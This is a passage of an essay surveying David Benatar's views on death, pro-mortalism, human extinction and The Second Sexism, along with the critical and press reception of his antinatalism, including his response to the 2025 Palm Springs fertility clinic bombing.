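Metz (2022), in *Does the lack of cosmic meaning make our lives bad?*, grants that we lack cosmic meaning and asks why we should mind. He thinks that the more remote the possibility of getting a good, the less reasonable it is to be sad about missing it, so it makes little sense to regret missing one we could never have had. Lougheed (2025), in *Benatar and Metz on Cosmic Meaning and Anti-natalism*, offers death as a counterexample. Living forever is about as remote a possibility as there is, yet deep sadness about having to die seems appropriate. To readers who doubt that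 immortality would be good, he says that we can at least regret not living much longer than we do. This fallback is weaker, because living to 150 is a much less remote possibility than mattering to the whole universe, so Metz could accept that we may regret dying sooner.

### Why death is bad even if life is

Benatar considers death a great evil, despite his bleak view of life, and calls it "the second jaw of our existential vice". In his view, death may end our suffering, but it gives us no cosmic meaning.

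His first reason is the deprivation account, which says that death is bad because it takes away the good that a longer life would have contained. Even a poor life usually has some good left in it. On this account, though, death is not bad for someone whose remaining life would have been little but pain.

Benatar thinks even this person loses something, because death annihilates him. In *Better to Return Whence We Came*, Sullivan-Bissett (2022) reports Benatar's example of a soldier who dies moments before something else would have killed him. Death deprives the soldier of almost nothing, yet it still seems very bad for him. She notes that other philosophers think the deprivation account can explain this case too.

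Benatar also uses a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Limbo Man can live his life straight through, or he can interrupt it with a coma, during which everything he cares about is on pause, and then live out the rest. He will have the same experiences either way. If he chooses the coma just to put off the end, death seems to be bad for some reason besides the goods it takes away. However, he may just be afraid. And if he could have slightly more good in his life by skipping the coma, it would be sensible to skip it, which suggests that delaying annihilation is not worth very much by itself.

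Benatar thinks that suicide can be reasonable when continuing to live would be worse than dying, and that this is the case more often than people assume. He also thinks suicide is always tragic, because it annihilates a person and harms others. If someone feels that their life is worth continuing, he counts that as a reason to continue it, even if they overrate how good their life is.

In January 2025 Benatar extended his account of death to other species in a lecture at the University of Toronto. In the abstract of *The Badness of Death for Animals*, he rejects the view, common even among defenders of animals, that death is not bad for them or is much less bad than it is for us. He argues that death is worse for some beings than for others, but that the difference doesn't neatly divide humans from other animals. If he is right, the killings he counts in the misanthropic argument are worse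 than most people suppose, even apart from the pain.

### Do his premises lead to pro-mortalism?

Pro-mortalism is the view that it is better for people who already exist to die. Benatar rejects it, but several critics think he is committed to it.

In *Better No Longer to Be*, McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett (2012) begin by applying the asymmetry to death. When someone dies, her pain ends, which is good, and her pleasure ends, which is apparently not bad. They compare Benatar to a person who says that nobody should start smoking and that everybody should stop. Such a person must think that smoking itself is harmful, not just starting to smoke. In the same way, they say, Benatar must think that existing is harmful, not just coming into existence.

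Benatar's reply is already in his table, where absent pleasure is "not bad" only if nobody is deprived of it. Someone who dies is deprived of it, unlike someone who never existed. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett answer that this works only if Epicurus was wrong. Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it hasn't come, and once it comes we no longer exist. Benatar says that hardly anyone believes this, since it implies that murder doesn't harm the victim. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett point out that he tells his own readers not to trust their intuitions, and in 2022 Sullivan-Bissett added that very few people believe Benatar's view either.

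They are right that Benatar is inconsistent, but this gives their conclusion little support. He only has to show that his view doesn't imply pro-mortalism by itself, and anyone who thinks death deprives us of something can accept the asymmetry and still want to live.

The quality-of-life argument causes him more trouble. If the rest of a person's life will contain much more bad than good, the deprivation account implies that death would spare her more than it took. Benatar says that death can't solve our predicament because it is part of it. Sullivan-Bissett answers with the case of Jill, who is bound to leave her verbally abusive partner when she moves abroad in a few months. The break-up will hurt whenever it happens, but that is no reason to wait. Benatar also says that annihilation is best delayed because nobody recovers from it. Sullivan-Bissett replies that this is no reason to delay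 it if the time gained is mostly bad. Benatar has also pointed out that the worst part of life often comes late. She thinks this shows at most that pro-mortalism becomes true of different people at different times.

In *Misconceived*, his 2022 reply to critics, Benatar divided lives into three groups. Some are good enough to be worth continuing whatever the person living them thinks. Others are so bad that thinking well of them makes no difference. The rest fall just short, and a cheerful view may improve them enough to make them worth continuing.

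This is coherent, and it would let him say that most people have good reason to go on living. But he needs most lives to be in the first or third group, which Harman doubted. He could say that annihilation is bad enough to make up the difference, but he gives no measure of how bad it is, and Limbo Man doesn't suggest that it is bad enough. So his reply protects the asymmetry argument but leaves the quality-of-life argument open to objection. Sullivan-Bissett's co-author on the 2012 paper took the result as a reason to reject Benatar's premises, while she says she is content to show where they lead. The first reaction seems better, because anyone confident that most people are better off alive has a reason to think that Benatar has exaggerated how bad their lives are.

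### Extinction

If everyone took Benatar's advice, humanity would die out. He accepts this and thinks it would be an improvement. In *The Case for Anti-Natalism*, an interview with FARSIGHT, he said that a world without humans or other sentient beings would be "a much better world" than ours.

Benatar favours extinction only through people choosing not to have children, because killing everyone would cut short lives that people want to continue. He also rejects coercion. He thinks contraception and early abortion are morally required, but that the law should not make them compulsory. He doesn't expect many people to follow his advice, and he thinks we should look after the interests of those who will be born anyway.

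The last generation would probably have a miserable time, with nobody younger to care for them or keep society running. Benatar doesn't think this justifies having children as we do now. He compares it to a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation has to create more people who will suffer in order to spare itself. But in *Better Never to Have Been* he allows that it might be justifiable to create a limited number of people while the population shrinks, so that the end is less terrible. This concession is humane, but it means that the good done to others can sometimes justify harming a few new people, and parents might want to make the same argument.

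The interviewer asked whether a future brain implant that removed pain would change his mind. Benatar replied by imagining an optimist in the ancient world who correctly predicts anaesthesia. He asked whether that would have justified having generations of children who would have teeth pulled and limbs amputated while awake. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on future technology to justify having children today, but it will not persuade someone who thinks most people who lived before anaesthesia had lives worth starting despite such pain.

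Many philosophers think that extinction would be a catastrophe even if nobody suffered. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick said that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent, because only killing everyone prevents all future generations. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, reason similarly. Benatar answers that the people who never exist will not miss anything, so the dispute depends on his claim about absent pleasure.

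Samuel Scheffler's objection is harder for Benatar to answer in that way. Scheffler thinks that to value something is partly to want it to last, and that extinction would end singing, friendship, jokes and nearly everything else people value. This is a loss by the standards of people who exist now, and it doesn't depend on what possible people would miss. Benatar calls the wish for our civilisation to continue sentimental. He would do better to say that, however much we value these things, we may not preserve them by creating people who will suffer. Van Niekerk (2022), in *Can human extinction be morally desirable?*, also disputes Benatar's conclusion and compares his position with Albert Camus's.

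Opposing procreation doesn't require welcoming extinction. If people alive now could live indefinitely, humanity could continue without any births. The misanthropic argument is even less tied to extinction, because the duty it supports would lapse if humans stopped doing so much harm. Someone who accepted only that argument could hope for a smaller, gentler humanity that might one day start having children again.

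## The Second Sexism and how antinatalism came to define him

Three of Benatar's four main books are about whether to create people and how good or bad their lives are. The exception is *The Second Sexism* (2012), whose title he adapted from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. It is about wrongful discrimination against men and boys, which he calls the neglected sexism because even most opponents of sex discrimination don't take it seriously.

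*The Second Sexism* grew out of an article of the same name in the journal Social Theory and Practice. In the article, Benatar (2003) set out his main examples and answered four objections. The journal printed four responses, and he replied to them in *The Second Sexism, a Second Time*.

### From disadvantage to wrongful discrimination

Benatar doesn't count every male disadvantage as sexism. One of his examples is haemochromatosis, a genetic condition that makes the body store too much iron and can be fatal. Men with the condition are more likely to fall ill than women, because women lose iron when they menstruate. This is a disadvantage of being male, but nobody has discriminated against these men. Benatar calls a disadvantage discrimination only if the choices of a person, an institution or a state helped to cause it, though he notes that some people would also count the effects of social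 customs and arrangements.

Discrimination can be fair. A medical insurer might pay for routine mammograms for middle-aged women but not for men of the same age, and women's higher risk of breast cancer might justify the difference. On Benatar's preferred account, discrimination is wrongful when no relevant difference between people justifies treating them differently. He calls wrongful discrimination on the basis of sex "sexism", and he doesn't think it has to be intentional.

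Some philosophers define sexism more narrowly. Richard Wasserstrom held that it requires a whole system of institutions and beliefs that concentrates power in the hands of men, which seems to rule out men as its victims. The definition matters less than it might seem, because someone who reserves the word for the oppression of women must still decide whether it is fair to conscript only men.

The article defined discrimination as unfair disadvantage from the start, so Benatar seemed to be deriving injustice from a definition. The book is better on this point because it separates discrimination from wrongful discrimination, so he has to show what is wrong with each practice.

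### The case of conscription

Governments have long forced men to fight, and men who refused have faced exile, prison or execution. Where the pressure was social, men who stayed at home risked shame and ostracism, often from women. The few societies that have conscripted women have almost always spared them combat. Conscription therefore disadvantages men, and it clearly discriminates against them because lawmakers chose to draft only one sex. Benatar still has to show that no difference between men and women justifies that choice.

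One candidate is that men are naturally more aggressive. Benatar found the evidence for this mixed. In the studies he reviewed, raising or lowering people's testosterone did not consistently change how aggressive they were. Only some studies of girls with a condition that exposes them to unusually high levels of male hormones before birth found them more aggressive than other girls. But his argument doesn't depend on settling the question, because even if men are naturally more aggressive, women may be aggressive enough to make good soldiers, and most men don't want to fight, or governments would not need conscription.

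People also say that women aren't strong enough for combat. Benatar replies that much of modern combat doesn't take strength, and that an army that needs strong recruits should select for strength, since some women are stronger than some men. A government that needs a large army quickly might answer that sex is a convenient guide to strength, but that answer is less persuasive because armies examine their recruits anyway.

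Others want to protect women from rape by enemy captors. Benatar points out that male prisoners risk torture and maiming, and that many may suffer sexual abuse too. He adds that this argument is risky for feminists to use, because a need for protection could equally keep women out of jobs they want.

In *The Second Sexism*, a review for Times Higher Education, the philosopher Simon Blackburn (2012) saw "a certain natural basis" for leaving war to men, because a few surviving men can father a great many children. Benatar had considered this in 2003. He thought it might explain why societies value women's lives more but couldn't excuse the practice. If it could, he argued, we might also excuse keeping women at home so that they wouldn't put off having babies for a career.

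Male-only conscription is Benatar's strongest example, because the law explicitly applies only to men and those drafted can die. Some feminists had already objected to drafting only men. When the US Supreme Court considered a challenge to the policy, the National Organization for Women supported drafting women, though other feminist groups opposed it.

### Violence, punishment and missing men

His other examples vary in strength. Corporal punishment is close to conscription in strength, since some countries have let schools or courts beat boys but not girls. On child custody, he cites a Californian study of divorces. When only one parent asked for the children to live with them, mothers got their wish in 90 per cent of cases and fathers in 75 per cent. In a review for Metapsychology, also titled *The Second Sexism*, Landau noted some less familiar examples from the book, including American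 rulings that made boys pay child support after older women had sexually assaulted them and become pregnant.

Men are also the main victims of most kinds of violence. In the American figures Benatar used in 2003, more than three times as many men as women were murdered. Men accounted for 90 per cent of war-related deaths in Kosovo in 1998–99, according to one study. It is harder to show that this is discrimination, because a robber who shoots a shopkeeper may not care about the shopkeeper's sex. Benatar's best evidence is a set of laboratory studies, most of which found that both men and women behave more aggressively towards men.

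He makes a more ingenious argument about the estimate by the economists Amartya Sen and Jean Drèze that the world was missing 100 million women. About 95 girls are born for every 100 boys, but men die younger, so Europe and North America have about 105 women for every 100 men. Parts of Asia have only 94. Sen used 105 as his baseline, which makes the shortfall there about 11 women for every 100 men. Benatar asks why Sen didn't start from the ratio at birth. By that measure, the richer countries are missing millions of men.

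Sen, however, wanted to know how many women had died because they got less food and care than men, so he needed a ratio from places where the sexes get similar care. If men die sooner for biological reasons, they are like the men with haemochromatosis, who are unlucky but not victims of discrimination. Benatar answers that if women died sooner, feminists would demand more money for their health whatever the cause. He may be right, but that would be evidence of uneven sympathy, not of how many men have died from unfair treatment.

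### What he says about women

Benatar accepts that women are worse off than men in most of the world, because traditional roles restrict them more. He is less sure about liberal democracies. In 2003 he wrote that women might be worse off there too, but that nobody could say so with confidence while researchers paid so little attention to men. Landau reports that in the book Benatar considers sexism against women more severe overall than sexism against men.

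He also doesn't blame feminism, since much of the discrimination he describes is older than the women's movement. He doesn't want quotas for men. Ally Fogg noted in the New Statesman that he spends a whole chapter arguing against affirmative action for either sex.

Someone who accepts all this might still want to deal with the greater injustice first. Benatar replies that by the same reasoning feminists could not object to sexist language while anyone was still practising genital cutting. He also thinks the two kinds of sexism share their causes. The belief that men are tough and women gentle sends unwilling men into battle, keeps women who want a military career out of combat, and leaves mothers with most of the childcare. On this point he and many feminists want the same changes.

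### Patriarchy and blisters

Landau found that most people he told about the argument thought it ludicrous at first, but many came to accept it after some discussion. He called the book "very well-argued". Blackburn thought Benatar made his case well and saw him as a peacemaker in the sex wars. But he disliked arguments over which sex has it worse, and said parts of the book reminded him of the Monty Python sketch in which four Yorkshiremen compete over who had the hardest childhood.

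Jones and Kelland wrote the most hostile academic review, *Second Sexism* (2013), for the feminist journal Hypatia's review site. They argue that patriarchy, by which they mean men's broad attempt to control the lives of women and girls, explains everything Benatar has noticed. In their account, patriarchal societies conscript men because they treat war as men's business. Men dominate public life, which includes gangs and armed robbery, so more men get killed. Schools beat boys because people think girls need protecting. Jones and Kelland compare men to someone who gets blisters on his hand while hurting another person, and doubt that the blisters should concern us much.

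In *Philosophy not Ideology*, Benatar called this the nastiest academic review the book had received. He objects that it treats men as a single unit. An eighteen-year-old conscript did not start the war and may never have harmed a woman. Benatar is surely right, even if patriarchy does explain conscription, because explaining how a practice arose doesn't make it fair to the people it injures.

Benatar suggests that rigid expectations of both sexes might explain patriarchy as well as the harms to men. If men suffered only as a result of controlling women, they should suffer less as that control weakens. But women won the vote without having to fight in wars, and schools that began to admit girls did not usually start beating them as they beat boys. Divorced fathers once got custody automatically, and they lost that advantage as discrimination against women declined. These examples count against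 a simple version of the patriarchy theory, but a more careful version might say that the male role has outlived the system that produced it. Benatar allows for this, and says that the harm to men would then no longer be a by-product of harming women.

Jones and Kelland also say that when powerful men send poorer men to war, the discrimination is about class. Benatar replies that it can be about both class and sex, just as a black woman can suffer from both racism and sexism. Their objection about violence is stronger. They deny that most male victims are attacked for being men, and he answers that they often are, though not always, which leaves it unclear how much of the violence against men he can count as discrimination. The two sides disagree less about what to do than the insults suggest, since Jones and Kelland say that both male-only conscription and the beating of boys should "probably"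 end.

Kelland continued the argument in 2014 with an article on the harm that men do when they rape women. Benatar replied in the same journal with *Rape and the Straw Man*.

### The press in 2012

By then, Suzanne Moore had already criticised the book in the Guardian. Her column, headed "The Second Sexism is just victim envy", appeared on 17 May 2012, a month after the book's publication, and Benatar replied in the same paper two days later. According to a newspaper article that Cannold reposted in *A mature debate is OK*, he used the preface to pre-empt the joke that a book about discrimination against men must be very short.

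In the Daily Maverick, a South African news site, Rebecca Davis objected that women do 66 per cent of the world's work for 10 per cent of its income and own 1 per cent of its property. Those are worldwide averages, and Benatar had already granted that women are worse off in most places. In *The Second Sexism and (the ethics of) the Fourth Estate*, he gave Davis some credit for trying not to caricature him, but complained that her disagreement with his conclusions often overcame that effort. On the same site, Rousseau (2012) wrote in *The new discrimination* that some critics were too offended by the premise to engage with the arguments, or even to read the book.

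The interest soon faded. The University of Cape Town's web page for *The Second Sexism* lists 31 items of media coverage, of which 27 date from April to August 2012 and only four are later. The page lists one translation, into Czech.

### How antinatalism became his signature

The University of Cape Town's corresponding page for *Better Never to Have Been* is far longer. It lists well over a hundred reviews, articles, theses and interviews up to the end of 2022, along with six translations, from the Czech of 2013 to the Polish of 2022, and a forthcoming Chinese one. Benatar compiled the list himself and is not strict about what he includes. Three comic strips are on it, as is an article about the man who regrets creating the labradoodle. The list shows how much attention the book has received, much of it hostile, but not how many people he has convinced.

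Philosophers took up the book first. Peter Singer discussed it on the New York Times website in June 2010 under the title "Should this be the last generation?" In 2012 the South African Journal of Philosophy gave a special issue to antinatalism, with ten articles and a 37-page reply by Benatar. The Journal of Value Inquiry did the same in 2022, again ending with a reply by Benatar. *The Second Sexism* never got comparable treatment after the exchange of 2003. One likely reason is that its conclusion was less new, because writers in the men's movement had used many of the same examples since the 1970s. The asymmetry argument also gave philosophers a short puzzle with a shocking answer, which they could work on without collecting data.

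Popular attention came later. In February 2014 Nic Pizzolatto, the creator of the television crime drama True Detective, named *Better Never to Have Been* among the influences on the series, along with books by Thomas Ligotti and other pessimists. Press interest peaked after *The Human Predicament* came out in 2017. That October, Benatar wrote "Kids? Just say no" for the magazine Aeon. In November the New Yorker published a profile of him. NextDraft's *Born Identity* quotes its line that he "may be the world's most pessimistic philosopher". He was a guest on Sam Harris's podcast on 5 December, and on 9 January 2018 he debated the psychologist Jordan Peterson on another podcast, The Renegade Report. The Italian translation prompted at least nine articles and interviews in Italy in December 2018 alone.

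By 2019 journalists were writing about antinatalism as a movement. Refinery29 described it that August as a popular Reddit movement, and the Guardian reported on "the rise of the anti-natalists" in November. Benatar appeared on the Exploring Anti-Natalism Podcast in March 2020, and later that year a group called Antinatalism International released an animated summary of his case. One antinatalist website has a page for his 2022 reply to his critics. Unlike *The Second Sexism*, his antinatalism gained him followers who called themselves antinatalists. Benatar also did much to tie himself to the position, since both of the main books he published after 2012 argue against having children.

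### Privacy, replies and people who haven't read him

Benatar says little in public about his private life, so profile writers rely on small anecdotes. Joseph Earp retells one from the New Yorker in an article for the Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation. When a pregnant colleague pressed Benatar on whether he was happy about her news, he thought about it and said he was happy, "for you". His reserve is useful to someone with his views, because critics are often tempted to explain pessimism by the pessimist's mood. In his list, Benatar says Harris acknowledged this fallacy on another podcast and "commits it anyway".

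He replies much more readily in writing, as he did in the campus disputes. He complains that nobody peer-reviews book reviews and that authors seldom get a chance to respond, so for some years he posted his answers beside the reviews, until there were too many to answer.

Benatar is least patient with people who haven't read the book. In January 2008 the American magazine The New Criterion attacked it in an unsigned piece, and Benatar accused the editors of "stunning arrogance" for reviewing a book they admitted they had not read. Vallicella rejects antinatalism but defended him in *A Defense of David Benatar Against a Scurrilous Attack*. Benatar describes a 2014 episode of the podcast Very Bad Wizards as two guys who haven't read the book discussing it "with great confidence". In his entry for their 2019 episode, he says they still haven't read it.

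### The Palm Springs attack

On 17 May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion injured four people and killed the attacker. He had called himself a "promortalist" and claimed several other views, including antinatalism. Reporters focused on antinatalism, which led them to Benatar and his 2006 book.

Benatar responded in an essay, *On Being Misinterpreted*, objecting to press descriptions of antinatalism as the "fringe philosophy believed to have inspired" the attack, since pro-mortalism has a much clearer connection with killing. He regards death as a serious harm and holds that killing people violates their right to decide for themselves when life has become worse than death. He also complained that readers of the coverage would hardly have known that he had repeatedly opposed violence.

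Even if critics are right that Benatar's premises lead to pro-mortalism, it follows only that death would be better for people. That gives nobody permission to kill them, so his appeal to rights would still rule out the attack.

He also answered those who wonder whether anyone should defend antinatalism in public. He wrote that Christians have killed abortion providers and vegans have sometimes turned violent, but nobody concludes that people should stop defending Christianity or veganism. This is a good reason not to suppress antinatalism. Reporters still had reason to mention the view, since the attacker claimed to hold it, but they could have explained in a sentence that antinatalism is about not creating people and that its best-known defender opposes killing them.
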